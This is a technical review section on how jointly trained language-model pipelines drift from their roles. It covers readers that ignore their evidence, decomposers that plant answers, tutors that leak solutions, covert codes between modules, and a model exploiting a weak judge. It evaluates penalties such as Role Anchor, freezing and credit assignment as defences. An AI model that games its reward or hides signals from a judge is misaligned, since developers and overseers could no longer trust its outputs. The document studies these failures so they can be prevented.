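Real readers use both sources, and a reader that drifts may start with higher accuracy. In the retrieval experiment of Cao and colleagues, the reader trained on the final score alone was more accurate than the one with a role penalty (0.447 against 0.380) but followed swapped evidence less often (0.589 against 0.869). If the swap test predicts accuracy on changed facts, the penalised reader is more accurate overall once the share of changed answers, $s$, satisfies

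$$s > \frac{0.447-0.380}{(0.447-0.380)+(0.869-0.589)} \approx 0.19$$

The real threshold is probably higher, because the swap test gives the reader the right passage, which the pipeline's search tool often misses. If the tool finds the passage for 42% of questions, as estimated earlier, and both readers fail on the other changed facts, the threshold is about 36%. So the drifted reader could still have the higher average accuracy after a fairly large update. But $s$ is a share of questions, not of documents, so it could be large even after a small update if users ask mostly about recent events.

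### A different corpus or search engine

Developers often train a search agent with one search engine and run it with another. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that trains on a fixed snapshot of the web and then uses live search. All the available tests of such changes use agents in which one model both searches and answers.

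Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with each of three search engines. BM25 matches keywords, and E5 compares the meanings of texts, either exactly or with a faster approximation. They tested each agent with all three engines and with Google, on 512 questions. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

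| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Approximate E5 | Exact E5 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 135 | 142 | 166 | 226 |
| Approximate E5 | 140 | 139 | 157 | 246 |
| Exact E5 | 148 | 146 | 160 | 242 |

None of the three agents did best on the engine it had trained with, although each should have if it had become dependent on that engine. Most differences within a column could be chance, since the standard error of each count is about 10. The gains from Google are much too large to be chance, so all three agents were able to take advantage of a better engine than the one they had trained with.

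However, these agents had all learned to search. Jin and colleagues also trained an agent with a fake search engine that returned random passages, and the agent quickly learned not to search. They didn't test whether it would start searching again with a working engine, which would have been a closer test of what happens to a drifted reader when its documents become useful.

A less extreme version of the same fault occurs in ordinary training data. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks 295,331 documents that three popular question sets rely on. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on missing documents. They added the documents and compared agents trained and tested on both versions. The scores below are exact-match percentages for an agent trained only on its final answer.

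| Trained on | Tested on the incomplete corpus | Tested on the complete corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete corpus | 36.2 | 43.7 |
| Complete corpus | 39.9 | 49.5 |

The agent trained on the complete corpus did better on both corpora than the agent trained on the incomplete one, even though it had not seen the incomplete corpus before. Two of the other three training methods gave the same result, and with the third the two agents were almost tied on the incomplete corpus. Familiarity with a corpus therefore mattered less than what the agent had learned from it.

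Zhao, Ding and colleagues suspect that training without the missing documents rewarded guessing. The agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 affected questions correctly at least once. On 866 of these, other attempts failed, so training reinforced the correct attempts, many of which were probably guesses from memory. When the researchers removed all the affected questions, the choice of training corpus changed the score by at most about one point. The agent then scored about 46 on the complete corpus, compared with 43.7 after training on the incomplete corpus with all 9,000 questions. The affected questions therefore seem to have lowered the score. But this doesn't establish that they taught the agent to rely on memory. It searched more often after training on the incomplete corpus, while agents trained by the other three methods searched less often.

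No one appears to have trained a pipeline with a separate query writer and reader on one corpus or engine and then tested it on another. Cao and colleagues' swap test comes closest, but it skips the search step.

### New kinds of question

More evidence exists on new questions. Chen and colleagues' pipeline, as mentioned earlier, scored about three points lower on ambiguous questions than a version trained on them. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, tested several systems more broadly. They trained each system on two question sets and tested it on those and five others. One system, DART, trains separate sets of added weights for reasoning and for tool use, both on the final answer. Their own system, DAC, trains a searcher and an answer writer with a different reward for each. These are the average exact-match scores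 with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| System | Two familiar question sets | Five new question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Search once and answer, untrained | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| DART | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| DAC | 43.6 | 41.8 |

DART outperformed the untrained system by more on the new question sets than on the familiar ones, so training on the final answer taught it more than the quirks of its training questions.

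A second comparison is less favourable to training on the final score. Park and colleagues tested a version of DAC with an 8-billion-parameter model in which they rewarded the searcher according to whether the final answer was correct. It scored 0.7 points lower than the standard version on the familiar sets and 2.0 lower on the new ones. The larger loss on the new sets fits the claim that such training transfers less well. But rewarding the searcher only for finding a document with the answer produced a similar pattern, with losses of about 0.7 and 2.9 points, so the final score may not be the cause.

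All seven sets contain questions about facts that haven't changed, so a reader that relied on memory could do well on all of them. A harder test would use facts that the model never saw in its original training and measure each module's behaviour as well as accuracy. No published test of a jointly trained pipeline appears to do both.

### Pairing modules from different training runs

Replacing a module shows whether the others had come to depend on the particular way it behaved. Researchers who study cooperation between artificial agents have a standard test for this, cross-play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without time to learn how it behaves.

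They illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they earn the amount it pays; otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1 every time. If one of them is paired with an agent from another training run, the two will probably choose different levers and earn nothing. Agents that have not trained together should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different payoff from the rest.

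The researchers then trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must exchange hints. Agents from one method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same method. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

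The remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so that partners can't agree on an arbitrary meaning for "blue". It raised the score with strangers to 15.32 and left the score with familiar partners at 23.93. Adding a task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised the score with strangers to 22.07. The ordinary test would have rated all these agents equally good.

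The same test would be easy to run on a pipeline. A developer trains it three times with different random seeds and pairs every query writer with every reader. In this invented example, the numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer A | **80** | 76 | 52 |
| Query writer B | 74 | **81** | 54 |
| Query writer C | 50 | 54 | **79** |

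The original partners, in bold, average 80, and the other six pairs average 60. Swapping modules between runs A and B lowers the score by only about 5 points, but every pair with one module from run C does much worse. Run C's modules have probably learned conventions that the other runs don't share, so A or B is a better choice for a developer who expects to replace modules.

Modules can drift from their roles even when the gap is small. If all three readers answered from memory, changing the query writer wouldn't lower the score. A decomposer that writes "Pecos County" into its sub-questions could also work well with an unfamiliar solver, since any solver can copy a name in plain English. Cao and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts may not transfer to new modules, but this one might transfer better than an abstract sub-question. A separate probe is therefore needed to detect role drift,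 since cross-play only detects private conventions.

When a module is tested with unfamiliar partners, the choice of partners also matters. Modules trained with the same code may share conventions that modules trained with different code lack. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore proposes pairing agents from different implementations of the same training method, after discarding implementations whose agents do badly even with their own partners.

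### What is known about replacing language-model modules

No one appears to have published a full cross-play test of a jointly trained language-model pipeline. The closest results suggest that large gaps are not inevitable. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with their own partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed two language models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, scored between the weaker model's 11.3 and the stronger model's 14.9. They showed no sign of the collapse that Hu, Lerer and colleagues saw, but the two models had never trained together on the game, so they had no private conventions that a new partner could fail to understand.

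*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) tests a setup a little closer to a pipeline. A controller learned to carry out one planner's instructions and then worked with other planners. Scores stayed between 9.2 and 10.2 across all the pairs, so the controller did not depend on one planner's phrasing. But the planner did not adapt to the controller during training, whereas it could in a jointly trained pipeline.

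Park and colleagues replaced the searcher in DAC, a jointly trained system, by giving its answer writer documents that two separately trained systems had found. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer writer answered 46.8% of questions correctly from a single search agent's documents and 46.6% from DART's, compared with 45.6% for each system's own answers. It reached 47.2% with documents from its own searcher, but that searcher also found sufficient evidence slightly more often. These results show no sign that the answer writer depended on the searcher it was trained with. This was an easy case, because the answer writer received only retrieved documents, and a searcher can't give the words in them new meanings. Notes or plans from another module could be harder to use.

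The scorer can also make a replacement look worse than it is. *s3* (2025) trains only a searcher and leaves the answer writer unchanged, so the answer writer can be a model whose weights are inaccessible. When Park and colleagues reproduced it with a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 14.0 on exact match, compared with 39.6 for a single agent trained to search and answer. When a judging model graded the same systems on meaning, they scored 48.9 and 49.0. The untrained answer writer was probably giving correct answers in a form that exact match rejected. A developer who replaced a trained answer writer with a new one could see a similar fall and wrongly conclude that the modules were incompatible.

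### Better parts that make a worse system

Replacing a module with one that performs better on its own task can still lower the final score. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Fixes That Fail*, before language-model pipelines were common. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if it improves a component on its own test but makes a downstream component worse, even after the downstream component is retrained on the new inputs.

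The main example is a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of photographs. One model estimates depth, and separate detectors use its estimates. A new version of the depth model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but after retraining, the car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The average error fell because the new version was more accurate for nearby points, but it was less accurate for distant points, where most of the cars were.

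The pedestrian detector failed for a different reason. With the new depth model, one version's precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu, Guo and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

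They also describe systems in which two upstream models make different mistakes and a downstream model benefits from comparing their predictions. If an update makes one upstream model more accurate but also makes its predictions identical to the other's, the downstream model no longer gains anything from the comparison.

Training a whole pipeline on one final score can address the problem with the car detector, because the upstream module then learns which errors matter downstream. But the developer has to repeat that training when a module changes, and this may be impossible if a cloud provider supplies the model.

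## Training penalties and limits that keep modules in their roles

Retraining a pipeline after every change is expensive, so a developer may prefer to keep the modules in their roles from the start. The simplest way is to limit what a module can see, write or learn. Such limits block particular shortcuts, but also some useful behaviour. A more flexible approach is to penalise a module for changing. Cao and colleagues designed such a penalty, Role Anchor, specifically to keep modules in their roles. It reduced drift in both of their pipelines, although mathematically it allows drift that did not appear in their experiments.

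### Limits on what a module sees and writes

A module can't copy from text it never receives. In the MuSiQue pipeline, the decomposer took names such as "Pecos County" from the passages. If only the solver received the passages, the decomposer would have to write "#1" for anything it didn't already know. This would do little harm on the question about Imperial, because the wording of the question already gives the steps of finding the county and then another county that borders it. But a decomposer that has seen the passages can add "Texas", which keeps a weak solver from confusing the town with the one in California. Cao and colleagues did not test withholding the passages from the decomposer alone. Their test without passages also withheld them from the solver, so it doesn't show how well the decomposer could plan without them.

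A module can still use its memory when documents are withheld. In Chen and colleagues' question-answering pipeline, the query writer sees only its prompt and the question, but it could still recall an answer and search for it by name. A module may also need the information the designer removed. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a single model that answered each sub-question in a separate context. Its stated reasoning became more faithful, meaning closer to what determined the answer, but some sub-questions made no sense without the missing context.

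A designer can also restrict what a module writes. The selector in Chen and colleagues' pipeline can output only passage numbers, the word "Document" and commas, so it can't write an answer for the reader to copy. They chose this restriction mainly to make training more stable. But the restriction also stops the selector from passing on any other information, such as the fact that Vermont plays in the America East Conference.

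Even this narrow format could carry a hidden message, because ten passages allow 1,023 different non-empty selections and a code for "yes" and "no" needs only two. The word-selecting networks of 2019 developed such a code, but only because the network that read the words was also being trained.

Format rules for free text are easier to get around. Suppose a rule requires every sub-question after the first to contain a reference such as "#1". It would reject "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?" but accept "Which other county borders #1, Pecos County?", which still names the county. It would also reject a legitimate plan that asks for the heights of two mountains separately and then compares them, because the second question doesn't depend on the first.

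### Freezing some of the modules

A frozen module can't drift, because its weights don't change. If it reads messages from other modules, freezing it also encourages those modules to keep using words in their usual sense. But another module can still take over its work. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, the student was frozen, but the tutor still learned to give it the solution.

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of freezing in a system where a main agent delegates research to sub-agents and combines their reports. They started each version from the same model and trained it on the same data. A judging model then rated whether each report helped or misled the research.

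| Version | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Main agent trained, sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both trained on the final score | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |

Freezing the sub-agents preserved the quality of their reports, while training them on the final score made helpful reports rarer. The differences in accuracy could be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Neither kind of training clearly improved on the starting model's accuracy. A version that adjusted each sub-agent's credit according to the judge's rating did slightly better, at 73.5%.

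The protection also depends on keeping the frozen copy for the sub-agents. When one model plays both roles, a developer may want to run the newly trained weights in both. Wu, Liu and colleagues point out that the main agent would then be working with sub-agents it had not trained with.

Other experiments showed more clearly that performance drops when modules don't all train together. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a main agent and its sub-agents earned more reward when both trained than when only the main agent did. *HiMA-Ecom* (2025) reports 44.0% accuracy for a shopping assistant whose modules trained together, and 40.0% when they trained one after another. Chen and colleagues got lower scores whenever they froze one of their three modules and trained the others jointly. Freezing the selector lowered scores the least, and they suggest this was because the reader learned to ignore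 unhelpful passages by itself. If so, the reader took over part of the selector's job, even though the selector's own behaviour stayed the same.

### Rejecting runs that break a rule

A developer can penalize a shortcut so that the model gains nothing by taking it, rather than making it impossible. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried two ways to do this with their tutor. One subtracted the penalty described earlier from the student's success rate. The other rejected the conversation and replaced the whole reward with a fixed negative number. They also trained each version with a planning step that the student couldn't see.

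| Reward rule | Without planning: leaked | Student's gain | With planning: leaked | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points | 7.4% | 17.0 points |
| Replace the reward with −1 | 5.3% | 12.6 points | 6.9% | 20.5 points |

Both rules kept leakage low. Rejection reduced the student's performance much more than the other rule did without planning, but slightly less with planning, so neither rule was clearly better in these results.

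The two rules differ most when every attempt at a problem breaks the rule. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a penalty that applies to every conversation cancels out:

$$(r_i - \lambda) - \text{mean}(r - \lambda) = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

Here $r_i$ is the student's success rate after conversation $i$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Training then favours the conversation that helped the student most, which may be the one that gave away the most. Under outright rejection, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't reinforce the leak, but the tutor also learns nothing from the problem. Groups in which every conversation leaks are common if the starting model usually breaks the rule. At the 93% leakage rate that Macina and colleagues measured for the untrained tutor model, 56% of groups of eight would contain only leaks if conversations were independent.

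Either rule also needs a way to recognise a violation. In the MuSiQue pipeline, a program could search each sub-question for the known intermediate answers. It would catch "Pecos County" but miss "the county whose seat is Fort Stockton", which identifies the same place. Training against the check would reward such descriptions. Something similar happened in *MONA*, where the loan summaries came to hint at nationality in ways the judge missed.

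### The usual penalty on distance

The penalty on distance from the starting model needs no list of forbidden behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the form that training programs often apply to each token:

$$\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The term compares the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to the token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the preceding tokens. It treats useful and harmful changes alike.

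A small example shows why a larger $\beta$ doesn't solve this. For a choice between two behaviours, the best possible result of training with the penalty is known exactly. The probability of behaviour $a$ with expected reward $r(a)$ becomes

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose a decomposer inserts answers 20% of the time at first, and that doing so raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.5, as in the earlier toy model. Suppose also that a query writer uses sharp queries 20% of the time, and that these raise the chance by 0.1. The final rates would be:

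| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Inserts answers | Writes sharp queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% |

The penalty holds back the legitimate change more than insertion because the legitimate change raises the reward less. When the penalty is strong enough to reduce insertion to 29%, the query writer learns almost nothing. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the related general point that the best model under such a penalty still sometimes produces bad outputs if the starting model did, so making them any rarer must lower the penalised reward.

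An experiment with a single model is consistent with this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a weak judge. Similar reward hacking remained at all penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, according to a stronger judge. The penalty can still keep a model fluent and training stable, but some recent projects omit it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

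One variant replaces the reference model with a newer version at intervals, which leaves the trained model more room to improve. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this variant to train a single model to reason more briefly. In a pipeline, it would also let modules drift further from their roles. Cao and colleagues' reader moved away from its passages gradually, and a regularly updated reference would have drifted with it.

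### How Role Anchor measures a role

Role Anchor penalises changes in how the role prompt affects a module, but not changes in the module's other behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the module a role prompt, which describes its job in full, and a neutral prompt, which omits the instructions they want to protect. For the reader module, the neutral prompt is "Answer the user's question. Format: a concise final answer."

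For each possible next token $v$ after the text $h$, they compare the probability under the role prompt $s_r$ with the probability under the neutral prompt $s_0$:

$$u_\theta(h,v) = \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid h, s_r)}{p_\theta(v \mid h, s_0)}$$

A positive $u$ means the role prompt makes the token more likely. Cao and colleagues call $u$ the role utility because a module that chose its words to maximise $u$, subject to a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from its neutral behaviour, would act exactly as it does under the role prompt. The same holds for any two prompts, so it isn't evidence that $u$ captures the role.

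The next step is centring, which subtracts the average over a set $C$ of candidate tokens:

$$\bar u_\theta(h,v) = u_\theta(h,v) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v' \in C} u_\theta(h,v')$$

Adding the same number to every $u$ doesn't change which tokens the role prompt favours, and centring removes such shifts. The loss is the average squared difference from a frozen copy of the module, saved before reinforcement learning:

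$$L_{\text{role}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{v \in C_t}\big(\bar u_\theta(h_t,v) - \bar u_{\text{ref}}(h_t,v)\big)^2\right]$$

The average runs over the positions $t$ in the module's output. Training then maximises the final score $R$ minus the losses of all modules $i$ that have a role:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_i L_{\text{role}}^{(i)}(\theta)$$

Proposition 1 in the paper states that the loss is zero exactly when $u_\theta(h,v) = u_{\text{ref}}(h,v) + c(h)$ for every token, where $c(h)$ depends on the text so far but not on the token. If the centred values agree, then $u_\theta - u_{\text{ref}}$ equals the difference between the two averages, which is the same for every token. Conversely, adding $c(h)$ to every value also adds $c(h)$ to the average, so centring cancels it.

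In practice the guarantee is weaker because the program compares only the current model's five most likely tokens, so zero loss doesn't rule out changes among the others. For instance, if training pushed "#1" out of the top five, the loss at that position would no longer reflect how the role prompt affects that token.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the decomposer is partway through a sub-question and can continue with "#1", "Pecos" or "the". Before training, the role prompt favours "#1":

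| Next token | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | $u$ | Centred $u$ | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#1" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.597 | 0.357 |
| "Pecos" | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.288 | −0.096 | 0.009 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.501 | 0.251 |

Subtracting the average $u$, −0.192, gives the centred values. If training makes the module ignore the role prompt, the two prompts give identical probabilities and every $u$ becomes zero. In that case, the squared differences are the numbers in the last column, and their average, about 0.206, is the loss.

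The next table compares this loss with the ordinary distance penalty (before it is multiplied by $\beta$) for three possible training results. Probabilities are in the order "#1", "Pecos", "the".

| Trained module | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | Role Anchor loss | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts as it did under the neutral prompt | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.206 | 0.092 |
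| Always acts as it did under the role prompt | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.206 | 0 |
| Changes under both prompts | 0.35, 0.53, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0 | 0.133 |

The module in the top row has lost its role, and Role Anchor penalises it as intended. The module in the middle row has learned its role so thoroughly that it performs it even without the prompt. Role Anchor penalises this module just as heavily, although users would notice no difference because the pipeline uses only the role prompt.

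In the bottom row, the role prompt still multiplies the odds of each token as it did before training, so the loss is zero. Without centring, it would be 0.026. Cao and colleagues want this freedom because it lets a module improve its general behaviour without a penalty. But in this example the module continues with "Pecos" 53% of the time under the role prompt, up from 30%. Role Anchor can't distinguish better general behaviour from a shortcut that the module learns under both prompts. In the actual experiment, insertion stayed at 14%, so the decomposer did not avoid the penalty this way within ten epochs.

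### How strong the penalty needs to be

The two pipelines needed very different penalty weights. In the retrieval pipeline, a weight of 0.02 raised evidence-following from 0.75 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. Larger weights lowered accuracy without further improving evidence-following. Cao and colleagues suggest that a small penalty helped because the reader's memory was less reliable than its passages. But the accuracy gain is about 12 of 176 questions, and the unpenalised reader in their main experiment scored 0.447, higher than any penalised one.

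The decomposer needed a larger weight. The main experiment used 1.00 for it and 0.05 for retrieval, as expected if the decomposer gained more reward from the shortcut. In the three-token example, ignoring the prompt everywhere would incur a penalty of 0.206 at a weight of 1.00 but only 0.004 at 0.02, while a correct answer receives a reward of 1. A developer therefore can't reuse a weight from one pipeline in another, and has to probe each role separately to choose its weight.

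Cao and colleagues also examined the weight updates to see whether the penalty redirects learning or only slows it. The evidence for redirection is stronger in the retrieval pipeline. Updates from successive epochs had an average cosine similarity of 0.32 without the penalty and 0.20 with it, so penalised training still moved in a fairly consistent direction. That direction was almost unrelated to the average update during the unpenalised reader's drift (a similarity of 0.006, compared with 0.22 for the unpenalised updates themselves). In the decomposer, successive updates had almost no similarity under the penalty.

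This result is limited because Cao and colleagues don't report how closely unpenalised updates from one random seed match the drift direction of another. Two training runs can change a model's many weights in nearly unrelated directions and still produce the same behaviour, so that similarity could also be near zero. If it is, the figure for the penalised reader doesn't show that it avoided the shortcut.

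The penalty added about 22% to training time for retrieval and 18% for the decomposer, mostly because the frozen reference had to process each output under both prompts. It needed little extra memory, because training changed only a small set of added weights and the reference was a saved copy of them. Cao and colleagues did not compare Role Anchor with measures that take less compute, such as freezing the reader, withholding passages from the decomposer or using the ordinary distance penalty.

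### Does the prompt capture the role?

Role Anchor assumes that the prompt's effect before training is a good stand-in for the job the designer had in mind. Cao and colleagues recommend checking this first, by testing the module under both prompts. Their own modules gave these results:

| Test of the untrained model | Role prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Follows swapped evidence (higher is better) | 0.659 | 0.580 |
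| Correct with a random passage (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.272 |
| Sub-questions with an answer entity (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.210 |

The role prompt helped in every case, but only by 0.07 to 0.08. If the two reader tests used the same 176 questions as the main experiment, each difference amounts to 12 to 14 questions, or about 1.5 standard errors. The decomposer's difference is more reliable because each question has several sub-questions.

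The check on the reader also used the wrong model, the one from before training on examples. The reader's reference was the model after that training, which followed swapped evidence about 86% of the time. These numbers therefore don't show how much the role prompt affected the actual reference.

The role prompt lowered the decomposer's insertion rate by 0.08, but the penalty prevented a rise of about 0.45, so preserving the prompt's measured effect can't by itself explain the penalty's larger effect. The prompt may also affect word choices that the insertion test doesn't count, or the penalty may have worked partly by slowing learning in general. Training with an ordinary distance penalty of comparable strength would help distinguish these explanations.

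The choice of neutral prompt determines what the penalty protects. The decomposer's neutral prompt also asks for two to four simpler sub-questions and explains the "#N" notation. It mainly leaves out the worked example and the warning against writing an answer from the passages. The contrast between the two prompts therefore concerns inserted names, which suits the experiment, but they differ little on how to split a question. If training made the decomposer worse at splitting under both prompts, the loss might barely change. The reader's neutral prompt leaves out much more, including the instruction to report when the passages don't support an answer. That may be why the penalised reader declined so often when it received a random passage.

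Prompts can also fail to produce the intended role. Su (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight language models as senior agents that had to weigh, check or pass on material from subordinates. They rarely adopted a planted procedural error (2.9% of rulings), but some followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions or left out witnesses' stated limitations in up to 65% of cited claims. Spelling out the duties in the prompt made these failures less common but did not eliminate them, and it also changed behaviour in the control conditions. Role Anchor would preserve the remaining failures and the side effects along with the benefits, just as it kept insertion at its starting rate of 14% in the MuSiQue pipeline.

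The method also requires access to a module's weights and token probabilities, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. It doesn't apply while an optimiser is rewriting the prompts, because the penalty needs a fixed role prompt for comparison. A developer could optimise the prompts first and add the penalty when training the weights. But if the optimised prompt already encouraged the decomposer to name the answers, Role Anchor would preserve that behaviour.

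## Separate rewards, limited foresight and prompt optimisation

Role Anchor adds a penalty to a final score that all the modules still share. A developer can instead give each module its own reward, or keep the weights fixed and optimise the prompts. A separate reward protects a role only if it contains information about the role that the final score lacks. Several methods compute the separate reward from the final score, so they don't meet this condition.

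### Local rewards that predict the final score

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, trained a separate reward model for each component of a pipeline. The training data come from comparisons:

1. Run the pipeline as far as the component and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the pipeline several times from each output and average the final scores.
3. Train the component's local reward to rate the output with the higher average above the other.

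If $y^+$ is the better output and $y^-$ the worse one for the same input $x$, the loss for local reward $r_k$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the local reward separates the two outputs more clearly.

The developer then improves each component against its own local reward, using reinforcement learning for weights and search for prompts or settings. This takes fewer runs of the whole pipeline. A change to one component can alter which outputs help the others, so the method updates the local rewards with new comparisons as it goes. It keeps a change only if the final score rises on a small validation set.

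Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the reward that minimises this loss ranks outputs by their expected final score. Maximising it therefore gives the same result as maximising the final score over that component while the others stay fixed. They tested the method on five pipelines:

| Task and measure | Unoptimised | Best rival method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
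| Product recommendation, accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions, accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search, mean reciprocal rank | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code, pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas reports an average relative improvement of 11.9% over the best baseline, but two of the five comparisons don't use the best baseline. For product recommendation, Optimas is compared with the unoptimised system, although a rival method scored higher. For code, it is compared with a rival method that scored lower than the unoptimised system. Using the strongest alternative for each task reduces the average improvement to about 10.6%, though Optimas still came first on all five tasks.

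The local rewards were fairly accurate. Given two outputs, they gave the higher score to the one with the higher expected final score 78% of the time on average, while GPT-4o as a judge chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. On HotpotQA, the local reward came to score short answers higher, and the optimised prompt then limited the length of the answer. This was consistent with the final score, F1, which penalises surplus words.

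The local reward would learn to favour role drift in the same way. In the toy model of the decomposer, the solver succeeds more often when the sub-questions contain an answer, so Step 2 would usually label the list with the answer as better. The local reward would learn to favour such lists, and a more accurate local reward would favour them more consistently. So a local reward fitted to the final score can't prevent drift from a role that doesn't affect that score, except by accident when the fit is poor.

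Local rewards make such a preference easier to detect. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues suggest altering a component's outputs and checking how its local reward changes. Before training the decomposer, a developer could replace "#1" with the correct name in a few hundred sub-questions. If the local reward rises, training will probably encourage the decomposer to insert names itself.

### Dividing the credit between two modules

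Credit methods divide the score of a run among the modules that produced it. The simplest is counterfactual credit, which is the score minus the expected score if something else had replaced one module's output. Shapley values average such differences over every order in which the modules could join the team. For two modules, the first one's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

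Here $v(S)$ is the expected score when the modules in $S$ run and simple substitutes replace the others. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) averages over the two orders in this way for a pair of agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) gives the properties that make the division fair: equal contributors get equal credit, a module with no effect gets none, and the shares add up to the result.

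The numbers below are invented. The substitute for a query writer might use the original question as the search query, and the substitute for a solver might be a program that copies the last name mentioned in the message it receives.

| Pair of modules | Neither works | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Credit, first | Credit, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer and reader, both useful | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
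| Planner that does everything, reasoner that returns blanks | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Decomposer with clean sub-questions, solver | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Decomposer that writes in the answer, solver | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the query writer adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The two modules' shares add up to 0.6, the amount the pair adds to the substitutes' score of 0.2. Simple counterfactual credit would give the modules 0.4 and 0.5, counting part of their joint contribution twice.

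The second row shows the lazy-agent problem. The reasoner earns 0.7 for returning blanks under a shared final score, but nothing under Shapley credit. If the planner gets a problem wrong, as it did with the letters of ELLIPSE, a reasoner that corrects the mistake earns positive credit, which is more than it would get for a blank. When the planner is already right, the reasoner has nothing to add and loses no credit by returning a blank.

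The last two rows show why fair credit doesn't stop a decomposer from planting answers. Planting raises the pipeline's score from 0.2 to 0.7. The solver's credit stays at 0.15, while the decomposer's rises by 0.50, the entire increase. This division is correct because the decomposer caused the extra successes. Fair credit therefore encourages planting as strongly as the shared score does, probably with less noise.

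A theorem in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) makes the point more general. The paper uses Shapley values to redistribute a run's reward among its actions, and the theorem states that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If planting answers is the best way to earn the original score, it remains the best way after the redistribution.

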